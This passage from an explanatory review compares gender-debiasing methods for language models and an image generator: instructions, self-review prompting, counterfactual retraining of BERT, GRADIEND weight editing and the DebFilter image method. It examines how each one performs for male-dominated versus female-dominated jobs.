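The examples were one-sided. Oba and colleagues generated 200 sentences of each type and kept those with the lowest perplexity, which are the ones each model predicted most easily. In the published top-ten lists, 48 of the 60 counter-stereotypical examples are about women entering male-dominated jobs, including all 20 for OpenLLaMA. The selection rule probably favoured official titles such as "plumber, pipefitter, and steamfitter", whose later words are easy to predict from the first. A developer could fix this by choosing equal numbers of examples in each direction, but couldn't detect the imbalance from the pooled score.

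Oba and colleagues examined three sentence pairs individually in LLaMA2, and the results suggest that the average might hide opposite effects. The plain instruction cut the bias score by 43% for a sentence about a female engineer and by 49% for one about a woman repairing a tractor, but raised it by 27% for one about a man who had always dreamed of being a father. Three sentences are weak evidence, and fatherhood isn't an occupation, but the split resembles GPT-3's one-way result.

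### Asking the model to review its answer

In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of making GPT-3.5 Turbo check for stereotypes. In one, the model explained which answer options relied on invalid assumptions before answering. In the other, it answered, was asked to remove bias from its answer, and answered again.

They used 15,556 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social group, including 2,812 about gender. None of the questions contained enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer was always "unknown" or an equivalent. The test therefore rewards making no assumption. Its score is

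$$S = (1-A)\left(\frac{2n}{m}-1\right)$$

where $A$ is the share of correct answers, $m$ is the number of answers that picked a person, and $n$ is how many of those followed the stereotype. Across all groups, the score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 with explanations and to 0.023 with a second attempt. In the second method, 19.5% of the new answers corrected a mistake and 4.5% replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Bias was similar to or lower than it was with OccuGender's six instructions.

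Gallegos and colleagues don't separate stereotypes about women from stereotypes about men. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of both, and a model always picks the woman. Half of its answers follow the stereotype, so $2n/m$ is 1 and the score is zero, which indicates no bias. Accuracy would expose this extreme case, because the model would never give the correct answer, "unknown". But accuracy after the second attempt was 82.1%, so the remaining errors could still favor one gender.

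Review may still suit questions about real people, since it prompts the model to identify missing information, but it helps less with a story that needs a male nurse.

### Changing the model itself

Retraining doesn't guarantee balance either. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) describes further training BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, on gender-swapped text. Afterward, the model associated female words much more strongly with male-dominated jobs, but it still favored female words for female-dominated jobs. According to Shrestha and Srinivasan, bias fell by more than 90% for male-dominated jobs and 58% for female-dominated ones.

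Shrestha and Srinivasan got a more even result by training models towards a 50-50 gender split for every job and penalising any deviation, whichever gender was ahead. In the standard-sized BERT, the bias score fell from 0.046 to 0.0005 for male-dominated jobs and from 0.164 to 0.0003 for female-dominated jobs. Two related models also showed reductions of more than 98% in both groups. The test used jobs and sentence templates that were not in the training set, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the reductions.

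This approach has an advantage over a general push towards women because its training signal changes direction depending on the job. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and success at filling blanks in short sentences may not carry over to conversations or stories.

The reductions were also less balanced when the target was the workforce. In the standard-sized BERT, the main version of the method cut the score by 77% for male-dominated jobs but barely changed it for female-dominated jobs, which had started much closer to the target. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the score by 62% for male-dominated jobs and 50% for female-dominated jobs.

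In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) edited models along a single gender direction. They took sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could" and calculated how training would change the model's weights if the right word were "she" and if it were "he". A small network then learned from the difference an adjustment that can push the model towards women, towards men or towards balance.

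The adjustment works strongly in both directions. Drechsel and Herbold measured the probability of female and male names in 500 stereotyped sentences with the name left blank. In the standard-sized BERT, the probabilities before editing were 41% for female names and 54% for male names. The version pushed towards women gave 95% female and 3% male, and the version pushed towards men gave 3% female and 94% male. Balance was harder to reach. RoBERTa, a related model, began at 56% female and 40% male, and its "debiased" version gave 40% female and 50% male, so it now favoured male names.

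A method that can push a model toward either gender doesn't necessarily treat male-dominated and female-dominated jobs equally. An edit could simply shift both groups toward women, raising the share of women among plumbers but also among nurses, who were already mostly female. Drechsel and Herbold report only overall probabilities and pooled benchmark scores, so their results can't rule this out.

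### An image generator tested in both directions

*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, May 2026) comes closer to the comparison needed for language models, although it studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text. Lee and Kim worked out how the model's internal representation of a job would have to change to produce women instead of men, and averaged that change over CEOs, firefighters and drivers. They added this average to the representations of other jobs to turn men into women, and subtracted it to turn women into men.

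They made 120 images for each job and applied the filter to half of them. An image classifier then estimated the percentage of women, $F$. The imbalance score is $|F-50|/50$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the same gender. The table gives averages of the published scores for individual jobs. "Strongly skewed" means a starting score of at least 0.8, which corresponds to at least 90% of one gender.

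| Direction | Number of jobs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men to women, all jobs | 54 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Women to men, all jobs | 30 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Men to women, strongly skewed jobs | 34 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Women to men, strongly skewed jobs | 7 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The comparison across all jobs is biased against the second direction because images of accountants and auditors were already close to even, so turning half of the women into men was bound to create a male majority. The strongly skewed jobs allow a fairer comparison. Their averages leave out jewellers, whose images seem to have shown mostly men from the start.

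The filter still worked less well from women to men, but the difference comes from a few jobs. Nurses went from 0.95 to 0.05, almost an even split, while secretaries, receptionists and housekeepers stayed above 0.86. Of the 34 jobs in the other direction, only janitors, labourers and geologists stayed that high. The size of the difference is uncertain because one group has only seven jobs and the paper's tables disagree about some jobs, such as translator and dentist.

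Lee and Kim say that reversing the filter has a comparable effect. This is true for nurses but not for secretaries, possibly because all three jobs used to build the filter were male-dominated. Building another filter from secretaries, receptionists and housekeepers would test that explanation. The method also requires someone to measure each job first and choose the direction, while a single debiasing instruction leaves that choice to the model.
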